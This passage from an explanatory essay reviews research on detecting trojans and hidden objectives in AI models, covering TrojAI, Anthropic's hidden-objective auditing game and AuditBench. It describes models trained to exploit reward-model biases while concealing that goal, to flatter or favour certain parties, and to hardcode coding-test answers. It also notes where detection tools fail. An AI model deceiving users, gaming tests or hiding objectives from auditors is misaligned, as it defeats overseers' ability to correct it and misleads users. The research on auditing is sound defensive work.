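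Nicolson and colleagues later tried their method on something closer to a real fault. They trained a network to read chest X-rays after removing from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no visible medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. The network could then use the device as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Of the 50 sentences that most strongly pushed this network toward "collapsed lung", 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. The researchers had planted this fault and had a normal network for comparison, but similar shortcuts also arise by accident.

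*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), the final report of the large US intelligence research program TrojAI, calls such accidents "natural trojans". It gives the example of a network that always associates cows with grass, and says that some methods for finding planted trojans can help find these flaws too. That makes the benchmark somewhat more relevant than its authors' caution might suggest.

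### From images to language models

TrojAI provides larger-scale evidence on recovering triggers. Its most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which works backward from the bad output to the input that causes it, much as feature synthesis does. Trigger inversion's advantage over statistical tests on the weights was clearest on larger models. But Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Casper's test of control would require removing a trojan completely without damaging the model, which they say nobody can yet do.

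The program also tried mechanistic interpretability directly. Its researchers trained sparse autoencoders, a common tool for dictionary learning, on the activity of two question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". If one of the learned components represented the trojan, the trigger should have changed which components were active more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the active components also differed on harmless text, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found a trojan component. This is weak evidence because they tested only two models, and Reese and colleagues suggest trying autoencoders trained with some knowledge of the trojan.

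Simple linear classifiers trained on a model's activations did much better at recognizing when a trojan was active. The median score for the best layer was 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the classifiers, so the method would not help anyone discover an unknown trigger.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted the harder task of finding what triggers a language model's bad behavior, assuming the auditor already knows what that behavior is. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They tried sparse autoencoders and other tools, but stopped with preliminary results and encouraged others to continue. *Who's the Evil Twin?* reports a similar difficulty, since few of its methods for image networks worked on language models, where effective audits needed some hints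 about the bad behavior.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a more open-ended test. One group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. They taught it 52 invented biases of these graders, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which showed that it had learned a general objective. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

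Four other teams then investigated without knowing any of this. Three had access to some of the training data and found the hidden objective. The key step was finding the few documents that described the biases. The fourth team had no access to the training data and did not find the objective.

The fastest team took 90 minutes, with one person using a sparse autoencoder to search for suspicious components. Anthropic found that a plain search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well. The autoencoder did better in another case. Searching the data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette brings up only more recipes, but the components active while the model writes that recipe include some about the graders' biases. Turning those components on and off also changed whether the model added chocolate. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and noted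 that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

A game like this works only once, because the teams then know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 language models for it to investigate. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests. Each behavior had four models, two trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behavior. Within each pair, one model was trained more heavily not to confess. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

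The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool uses a second AI model to write many openings for raw text, which the model under investigation then continues outside its role as an assistant. The next two best tools were also black-box, meaning they needed no access to the model's internals.

Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On those models, the five tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

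One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles a trojan. The model gives entirely positive feedback, but only to people who say they work at Anthropic. No interpretability tool helped the agent find this. A black-box tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It worked because the model kept inventing users from Anthropic.

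Sheshadri and colleagues warn, as Casper had, that behaviors trained in deliberately may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. They also used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools. One model they tested cheats on coding tests by hardcoding the expected answers. An autoencoder showed components related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy compared with coming up with the right one. Casper had told Filan something similar in 2023.
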